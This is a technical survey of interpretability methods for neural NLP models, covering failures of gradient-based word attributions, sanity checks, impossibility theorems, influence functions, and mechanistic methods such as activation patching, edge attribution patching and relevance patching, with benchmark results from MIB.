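Bastings and colleagues advise using the L2 gradient norm to check whether a BERT classifier relies on a simple combination of tokens, but Poerner and colleagues, who tested convolutional and recurrent networks, recommend LRP and DeepLIFT. To choose a method for another model, a developer can add a shortcut like the suspected one to the training data, train the model, and check which method finds the shortcut.

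## Where gradient explanations mislead

Benchmarks show how often attribution methods fail, but rarely why. Several papers have traced failures to specific causes, most of which affect only some methods. For example, the plain gradient avoids two problems that affect gradient times input.

### Removing the least important words

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked at the words with the lowest scores instead of the highest. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word and rescores the shorter text, as long as the model's prediction stays the same. One would expect the remaining words to be the ones that support the prediction.

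They scored words by gradient times input and didn't test the gradient norm. They report that scoring words by deleting each one in turn selected the same words for removal, so the results don't depend on the gradient being a rough estimate.

The three tasks were finding a question's answer in a paragraph (SQuAD), language inference (SNLI), and answering a question about an image (VQA). The researchers shortened the question or hypothesis and left the paragraph, premise or image intact. To shorten the text as much as possible, they followed up to five candidate deletions at each step instead of one.

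The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. For each task, the researchers also gave people either the full or the reduced versions of 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. Human performance is in percent (F1 for SQuAD, accuracy for the rest), and the last two columns show results after an attempted remedy.

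| Task | Words left | People, full text | People, reduced text | Words left, after remedy | People, reduced text, after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 4.97 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.4 | 27.7 | 2.20 (all SNLI) | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.4 | 52.7 | | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.2 | 60.6 | | 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.87 | 51.9 |

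When people had to choose between these remnants and randomly shortened texts of the same length, they preferred the remnants only 42% to 62% of the time.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for being confident on complete questions and never trains it to be less confident on fragments. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph named the practice sites of both teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score. Without it, the question has no single answer, but the model's confidence in the start and end of its answer hardly changed, from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88. The low score was therefore correct, because the model didn't need the team's name. The researchers argue that the fault lies in the model rather than the explanation.

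That defence works for the first deletion but less well for later ones. In another question, removing a single other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important, even though the prediction stayed the same. A word's score describes the effect of changing that word in the current text, and it can be useless for predicting what happens after several changes.

The remnants are also weaker evidence of a flaw than they seem. Because the scores are signed, the "least important" word is often one that counts against the prediction, and removing it makes the model more confident. A language inference model must also choose one of its three labels, even if the hypothesis is just "dancing". The remnants may contain real clues, too. A different model, given 150 reduced SNLI examples, made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement would be about a third,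 so the two models had probably learned some of the same associations from the data.

The attempted remedy was to train the models further to be unsure about the remnants. The new objective adds the entropy $H$ of the model's output on reduced texts $\tilde x$ to the usual log-probability of the correct label:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y\mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

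Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, and the Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts didn't have this effect. But the remedy was only partial, since people still did far worse on the longer SQuAD remnants than on the full questions.

### Explanations of untrained models

An explanation that reflects what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

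The plain gradient passed both tests because its maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed the first test because its maps stayed the same however many layers had random weights. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without a trained model.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. With absolute values, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input dominates the product. When they multiplied images by random vectors instead of gradients, the images' structure still showed.

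The same arithmetic applies to text. If the gradient is a random vector whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\nabla_t F\cdot e_t$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|e_t\|_2$. Its sign is random, but words whose embeddings have large norms still tend to get large absolute scores. This is a particular risk for NLP studies that rank words by the absolute value of this dot product or by the L2 norm of the elementwise product.

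The gradient norm doesn't multiply the gradient by the embedding, but its success on images doesn't guarantee success on text. In experiments by Atanasova and colleagues, gradient norms from untrained LSTMs still agreed with human rationales better than a random ranking did. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a method explains the model well, since a method that generated random numbers from the model's weights would pass the first one.

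*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps from a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation then both passed, so these checks gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, the maps from every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified changed when the weights were randomized.

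### Shifting every input by the same amount

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built pairs of networks that compute the same thing from differently coded inputs. The second network receives $x + m$ wherever the first receives $x$, with the same vector $m$ for every input. Its first layer has the same weights $w$ but a different constant, $b' = b - w\cdot m$, so that

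$$w\cdot(x+m) + b' = w\cdot x + b$$

Everything after this step is identical, including the prediction and the gradient, but gradient times input changes from $\nabla F\cdot x$ to $\nabla F\cdot x + \nabla F\cdot m$. The researchers confirmed this on a network that recognises handwritten digits by shifting the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. The plain gradient's maps stayed the same, while those of gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. SmoothGrad changes only if the method whose scores it averages changes.

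One can do the same to the toy model with the input "the film dull". Adding $(3, 0)$ to every embedding, including the padding token's, and subtracting 12 from the output leaves the score at 2.3.

| Word | L2 norm, before and after | Gradient times input, before | Gradient times input, after | Integrated gradients with padding baseline, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2.24 | 0 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
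| film | 1.12 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
| dull | 1.12 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.75 |

With gradient times input, "the" rises from last place to first, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The new scores are correct as comparisons with a vector of zeros, but zero in the new coding corresponds to $(-3, 0)$ in the old one. Integrated gradients with the padding baseline isn't affected because the baseline shifts with the word vectors, and the same would be true with the mask token as the baseline.

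Some baselines are less safe. For digits, an all-black image worked when the researchers shifted every pixel by the same amount, but failed when they added a checkerboard pattern, which a uniformly black image can't contain. Another shift made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data first would have prevented many of these failures but isn't a general solution. They also point out that a similar error in a language model would be much harder for a person to notice than the cat.

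The gradient norm has a similar weakness, because it changes when the embeddings are stretched instead of shifted. For example, two words might have gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, with L2 norms of 3 and 2.83. Halving the second entry of every embedding and doubling the weights applied to it leaves the predictions unchanged, but the gradients become $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 4)$, so the second word now ranks first with a norm of 4.47. Gradient times input isn't affected, because the halved entry and the doubled derivative cancel out. Kindermans and colleagues accept that gradients can differ between networks with different weights, even if their predictions are identical.

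In these examples, the recoding is known. But *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) notes that someone can also deliberately distort a model's gradient scores without changing its predictions.

### What complete attributions can't tell

Much of the appeal of integrated gradients is that it is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness can make a method worse at describing how the model behaves near the actual input. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Here, "linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

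The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output behaves as one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, for example whether it rises or falls. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline must lie at least partly outside that range.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

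Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the probability of answering correctly when the first of two possible behaviours is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of answering correctly when the second is. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Attribution scores guarantee no better result than tossing a coin, which gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to exactly 1.

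If a function $F$ has a single input, with value 2 and baseline 0, completeness requires that input's score to be $F(2) - F(0)$, regardless of how $F$ behaves near 2.

| Function | $F(0)$ | $F(2)$ | Integrated gradients | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(2x,\,3-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive score therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule made no difference.

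The theorem doesn't cover the gradient norm because gradients aren't complete and don't use a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, which complete and linear methods don't guarantee. The norm shows this sensitivity for a whole embedding, but not which direction would raise the score. The theorem doesn't cover gradient times input either, since it isn't complete in general, but that isn't evidence that the method works.

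Gradients are less informative for text than they seem. They are guaranteed to describe only the effect of tiny changes to the embeddings, and *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that such changes never produce another real text. Even a gradient near zero doesn't rule out a large effect from removing words, as with "I hate the movie" in the simple recurrent network of Li and colleagues.

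The theorem is about the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could identify whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The experiments didn't include text.

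Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. This can take many runs for continuous features. They estimate that checking ten pixels for a hidden watermark would take about 20,000, assuming a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. A question about words can take far fewer, and testing whether "her" matters compared with "his" takes only one extra run. The theorem also doesn't apply to the effect of replacing a word with the baseline itself, which sequential integrated gradients measures exactly.

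*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses the separate problem of strongly correlated features. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so no single ranking can be faithful to all of the models. For example, one review classifier might rely on "excellent" and another on "superb". A ranking can still be right for one particular model, but it may not hold for retrained models or for the task in general.

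### What a list of word scores can't express

Even perfectly accurate word scores would not show how the words interact. The earlier toy model of negation is $F = g(1-2n)$, where $g$ is 1 if "good" is present and $n$ is 1 if "not" is present. A second model, $F = -n$, ignores "good" and treats "not" as a negative word.

| Text | $F = g(1-2n)$ | $F = -n$ |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
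| not good | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients for "not", "good" in "not good" | −1, 0 | −1, 0 |

Only the first model has learned negation, but the explanations of "not good" are identical for both models. Gradient norms have the same limitation. They are 2 and 1 for the first model and also for a model that only adds up negative evidence, $F = -2n - g$. To show the difference, an explanation needs at least a score for the pair of words, as in contextual decomposition. But a text of 27 tokens has 351 pairs, and a rule can involve more than two words.

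Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, suspected that this limitation matters more for language inference than for sentiment. They compared gradient times input with influence functions, which score training examples instead of words. The influence of a training example $z$ on the prediction for a text $x$ is

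$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta L(x)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ the loss (computed for $x$ on the predicted label), and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the model would probably be less confident in its prediction if $z$ had not been in the training data.

The study trained BERT on 10,000 examples for each task. To check the influence scores, it removed the 10% of training examples with the highest scores and retrained the model. Confidence in the original predictions fell by 6.0 percentage points for sentiment and 11.6 for language inference. Removing random examples instead lowered confidence by 1.7 points for sentiment and raised it by 0.1 for language inference.

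They then removed one word from each test text and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten. If the two kinds of explanation agree, removing the word with the highest gradient score should change this top-ten list the most.

| Word removed | Sentiment, examples unchanged | Language inference, examples unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
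| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Lowest (most negative) score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

This happened for sentiment, but for language inference, removing the word with the most negative score changed the list more. Han and colleagues conclude that the methods agree on sentiment and disagree on language inference. In both tasks, however, removing words with extreme scores changed the list far more than removing words with median scores. The gradient scores therefore did separate words that mattered from words that didn't, and the methods disagree about which direction those words pushed the prediction.

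The disagreement also doesn't prove that interactions are the cause. Gradient times input works badly on BERT even when a single planted word determines the label, so the choice of method may be part of the problem. The samples were small, with 50 test texts for sentiment and 30 for language inference.

The training examples are better evidence for the argument. In one test pair, BERT correctly predicted that the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs had little to do with managers or the passive voice, but in all of them the premise and hypothesis shared many words. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". BERT may therefore have learned the rule that a hypothesis follows if its words appear in the premise. No score for "secretary" or "encouraged" could express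 this rule, because it depends on which words the two sentences share.

Han and colleagues plotted each training example's influence against its share of overlapping words and fitted a quadratic curve. The quadratic coefficient is positive when the most influential examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction, have high overlap. It averaged about 0.0033 on test pairs built to have complete overlap, but only 0.00065 on ordinary pairs. When they added "not" to the hypotheses in the complete-overlap pairs, the effect of overlap fell sharply and training examples containing negation became more influential.

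The researchers caution that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used the rule. Influence functions don't reveal the rule either, so someone has to guess it before measuring it. They are also approximate for networks like BERT, and computing them for one test text took about ten minutes on a graphics processor with only 10,000 training examples.

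## From input words to internal components: mechanistic methods

Researchers have to look inside the model to find a rule that word scores can't express, such as the word-overlap rule in language inference. Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a network compute an output, and how. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the field back to work older than its name, including Li and colleagues' visualisations of recurrent networks.

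The parts can be any size. A unit, or neuron, is one entry of a hidden vector. An attention head is one of several sets of attention weights that a Transformer computes in parallel in each layer. Researchers also study whole feed-forward networks and the connections between parts.

### Verb number in an LSTM

Subject-verb agreement shows how the two approaches differ. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", a good input attribution method gives "boy" the highest score for the verb form "greets". The better methods usually did this in tests by Poerner and colleagues. The score doesn't explain how the network retains the information that the subject is singular after reading "cars".

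Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the units that carry this information. They used an existing language model with two layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia with no special training for verb agreement. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The table gives this accuracy in percent. A dash means it fell by less than 10%.

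| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Of the 1,300 units, only units 988 and 776 were ones whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance when the noun between the subject and verb differed in number from the subject. Unit 988 matters for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones.

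A unit keeps its content unchanged if its forget gate is 1 and its input gate is 0. Unit 988 opens its input gate at a singular subject and stores the number. It then keeps its forget gate open and its input gate almost closed while the model reads "near the cars". Its output gate opens just before the verb, and its output weights favour singular verb forms.

These gates need a signal for when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict, from all the hidden units, how many phrases are still open at each word of a sentence, and examined the units with the largest weights. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb comes in between, and then its activity drops abruptly. It has exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of the two number units and exceptionally negative connections to their input gates.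 While it is active, it therefore makes the number units keep the stored number and prevents new nouns from changing it.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for number units 776 and 988 because it comes from the unit's activity and connection weights. Removing unit 1150 alone didn't have the consistent effect that removing either number unit did. However, removing the whole group of syntax units reduced accuracy on most sentences with an intervening noun more than removing random groups did.

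Removing units one at a time also missed redundant units. No single unit was essential for simple sentences such as "the boy greets", because about ten other units all store the number of the most recent noun. When the researchers removed all ten, accuracy on these sentences fell more than when they removed random groups of ten. Removing one word at a time fails in the same way when a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", because the remaining word can still support the prediction.

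A high score for "boy" is evidence that this prediction depends on that word, but it doesn't show whether the network tracks the subject or just uses the first noun. The ablation is evidence that this model needs unit 988 to retain the subject's singular number across a plural noun. It doesn't show that every LSTM uses a single unit for this, although the main findings held when the researchers repeated the experiment on models trained from other starting points and with other settings.

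The ablation also doesn't show which word set the unit in a particular sentence. In "few if any events in history", it could be "few" or "events". One could find out by attributing the unit's stored value to the input words, since an attribution method can use any number in the network as its target score. The two approaches would then complement each other, but Poerner and Lakretz studied different networks, so their results don't combine into an account of a single model.

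### Activation patching and circuits

Setting a unit to zero has the same drawback as setting an embedding to zero, since the rest of the network may never have received that value in training. Activation patching instead replaces a component's activation with the value the same component had on another input. A common test uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary", and a second prompt that swaps the roles of the names so that the answer is "John".

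Let $F$ be the target score, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". If a component has the value $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second, its effect is

$$\Delta = F(a') - F(a)$$

where $F(a')$ is the score on the first prompt after the replacement. Everything downstream of the component is recomputed. Suppose the score is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If replacing the output of one attention head lowers the score from 3 to 1, that head carries much of the information that distinguishes the prompts.

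The second prompt therefore determines which question patching answers, much as the foil does in a contrastive explanation. Both prompts require a name, so patching won't find the components that make the model predict a name at all. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the second prompt uses a random name instead, the experiment explains how the model prefers the right person to a random one, which is a different task.

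A circuit is a set of components and connections that together perform a task. To test one, researchers patch everything outside it and measure how much of the original behaviour remains:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference with only the circuit intact ($C$), with everything patched ($\emptyset$) or with the whole network intact ($N$). A value of 1 means that the circuit alone has the same average logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues call this ratio faithfulness, using the word more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do. It measures whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour, not whether a description of what the parts do is correct.

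### Gradient times input on a hidden unit

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every component. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Counting each neuron separately at each position of a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion components to patch.

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed under that name in 2022, estimates all these effects together. It treats $F$ as a function of the component's value and uses the first-order Taylor expansion:

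$$F(a') \approx F(a) + \nabla_a F \cdot (a' - a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a F\cdot(a'-a)$$

This is gradient times input applied to a hidden component, with another run of the model as the baseline. If the component is a word's embedding $e_t$ and the replacement is the zero vector, the formula gives $-\nabla_t F\cdot e_t$. The sign is reversed because patching measures the change caused by replacing the embedding, whereas gradient times input measures what the word adds compared with zero.

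The method needs one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass, whatever the number of components. The other main input attribution methods have counterparts too:

| Applied to input words | Applied to internal parts | Passes for $n$ words or parts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Activation patching | About $n$ forward |
| Gradient times input | Attribution patching | 1 or 2 forward, 1 backward |
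| Integrated gradients | Attribution patching with integrated gradients | One forward and one backward per step, or more |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Relevance patching | 1 or 2 forward, 1 backward |

The gradient norm has no direct counterpart in patching because a patch specifies both the direction and the distance of the change. Multiplying the norm of $\nabla_a F$ by the length of $a'-a$ gives only an upper bound on the size of the linear estimate. A component with a large gradient can still have no effect in this experiment, for example if its value is the same on both prompts.

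Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to rank components by the size of their estimated effects, then patching the highest-ranked ones exactly. Exact patching reveals components whose effects were overestimated, but it doesn't recover important components ranked near the bottom, so most of their work concerns these misses.

### When the linear estimate fails

Saturation can make attribution patching underestimate or overestimate an effect. If the output is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$ and patching moves the hidden unit $a$ from 2 to 0, attribution patching misses the effect because the gradient at 2 is 0, just as gradient times input did. If the prompts are swapped, $a$ moves from 0 to 2 and the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 2 because the gradient at 0 is 1 and the distance is 2.

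In a Transformer, attention often makes the linear estimate inaccurate. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions according to the difference between their scores. If the difference is 6, the first position has a weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight with respect to the difference is about 0.0025. A patch that changes the difference to −6 moves nearly all the attention to the other position, but the linear estimate is that the weight falls by only 0.03.

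Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the keys and queries, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. To remedy this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A component can also influence the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9 and reduces the estimated total to 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This requires a backward pass for every layer.

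They tested their methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the other approximations they tried, and the two corrections further reduced the number of important components it missed. The method worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on matched prompts. Because it may still miss some components, they propose patching random groups of the low-ranked ones to estimate how large an overlooked effect could be.

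The estimate can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were, on average, about twice as large as the exact effects.

The error grows with the size of the change. The first term that the Taylor expansion leaves out is $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$, where $\delta = a'-a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling the change doubles the estimate but quadruples this term. Attribution patching should therefore be more accurate for single neurons than for a whole layer's output.

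Several papers from 2026 address this error:

- *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction based on second derivatives.
- *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. The errors of individual components were also similar on different sets of prompts, so one can measure them on a few examples.
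- *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that a gradient computed halfway between the two runs gave a closer estimate at most of the places it tested inside the network.

The method's reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied both kinds of patching to models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.09, not significantly different from zero. When the researchers changed the direction words in the instructions, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

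### From components to edges

Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to edges, each of which carries the output of one component into the input of a later one. The method can therefore distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that acts through another head. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes the absolute value of $\hat\Delta$ for every edge, averages it over many pairs of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

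Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier method that patches edges one by one and removes those with little effect. On two of three tasks, EAP was better at recovering the circuits that researchers had previously worked out, which is surprising because EAP only approximates the effects that ACDC measures. Running ACDC on the reduced set of edges from EAP improved the results further. The reference circuits are imperfect, as they acknowledge, so agreement with them has some of the same problems as agreement between word scores and human rationales.

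The choice of target score can also make EAP fail completely. ACDC's developers recommended the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions differ from the original ones. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues instead used measures like the logit difference.

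A version with integrated gradients, usually called EAP-IG, replaces the gradient in $\hat\Delta$ with its average over several points between the two runs.

One variant mixes the embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each mixture and collects the gradients at all edges together. Another mixes the hidden values one layer at a time, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. With enough steps, mixing the hidden values gives the correct effect for the saturated unit. Mixing the embeddings doesn't guarantee this, because a hidden unit's value may not change linearly as the embeddings do.

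### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If LRP gives a component with value $a$ the relevance $a\cdot\rho$, relevance patching scores it as

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{RelP}} = \rho\cdot(a'-a)$$

The coefficient $\rho$ comes from a backward pass that treats some parts of the network as constants. It treats the standard deviation in the normalisation steps as a constant, which avoids the cancellation that probably made gradient times input useless on BERT. It does the same with attention weights, as Arras and colleagues did with an LSTM's gates. For the smooth version of the ReLU that many Transformers use, it replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input, which helps with saturation as in the tanh example. Where a network multiplies a signal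 by a gate, it splits the relevance equally between the two.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on eight language models with 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John. For feed-forward network outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while relevance patching had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

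Keys and queries affect the output only by changing the attention weights, so treating those weights as constants gives keys and queries no relevance, however important they are. The simplified LSTM in the coin-collecting game had the same problem with its moneybag. Relevance patching therefore can't replace the correction that Kramár and colleagues made for keys and queries, though it does improve the estimates for feed-forward outputs.

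Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also studied verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. About 100 features reproduced most of the model's preference for the correct verb, whereas reproducing half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Relevance patching found circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and it required much less computation.

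This is compatible with the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found. Their experiment shows which individual units are necessary for an LSTM to do the task, while the Pythia experiment measures how many parts of a Transformer are sufficient. Even an essential unit in the LSTM depends on many others to detect whether a word is singular or plural and to use that information to choose the verb form.

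### Results on the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on equal terms. Its tasks include completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method ranks the edges of a model. The benchmark then keeps a share of the edges, patches the rest and calculates the ratio $f$, repeating this for ten shares from 0.1% to 100%.

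Mueller and colleagues summarise the resulting curve with two measures. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The table gives CMD for some combinations of task and model. The last column scores how well each method separates edges inside a known circuit from edges outside it, in a model they trained to contain that circuit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

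| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with average values as baseline | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
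| EAP-IG, mixed embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, mixed hidden values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG with mixed embeddings did best on average. Integrated gradients greatly improves the result for Qwen on the names task, but plain EAP does better for Llama on both tasks in the table. Ranking whole components does badly, partly because including a component adds all its outgoing edges, so the resulting circuits can't be as small.

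Exact patching does worse than its approximation on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the poor results. It also measures each edge on its own, while the test patches many together. Two edges that carry the same information will each seem unimportant when measured alone.

The baseline matters as much for internal components as for input words. On GPT-2, EAP scores 0.03 with values from the second prompt and 0.29 with average values, where lower is better. The test also patches in values from the second prompt, so it favours that baseline. On the known circuit, where the correct edges don't depend on the patching test, average values did slightly better.

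Researchers competed on the benchmark in a 2025 shared task. The organisers report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that combining several methods and leaving out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### Matryoshka attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train the scores instead of calculating them from a formula. Every component $j$ has a score $s_j$ and a mask value $\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c)$ between 0 and 1. During training, the model uses the mixture

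$$\alpha_j a_j + (1-\alpha_j)\,a'_j$$

in place of the component's normal value $a_j$. At each step, the program picks a random circuit size $k$, sets $c$ so that the mask values add up to $k$, and adjusts the scores to keep the original behaviour as strong as possible. Because $k$ varies, the result is a ranking that works for circuits of all sizes, with smaller ones nested inside larger ones.

Arora and colleagues prove that the method's gradient in the first training step is gradient times input, computed on the partly patched model and shifted by a constant. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores match integrated gradients, again up to a shift and with some parts of the path weighted more than others. Any advantage over integrated gradients must therefore come from the later steps, when the scores adapt to each other.

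On MIB's secret test set, the method had an average score of 5.6 on CPR, the main measure in these comparisons, while the runner-up had 1.95. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. The method's circuits therefore had on average more than five times the full model's logit difference, presumably because they leave out components that work against the answer. Their average distance from 1 is at least 4.6, so they would do far worse than random circuits on CMD. The result shows that the method is very good at finding components that promote an answer, which is what it trains for, but not that these circuits describe how the intact model reaches its answer.

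Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because the logit difference has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the area. They also measured how often a circuit still scores the right answer higher, giving more weight to small circuits. On this measure, their method was better than integrated gradients or slightly behind it, depending on the kind of component. The weaker gradient methods' results differed from theirs mainly on the feed-forward networks, where relevance patching had also brought a large improvement.

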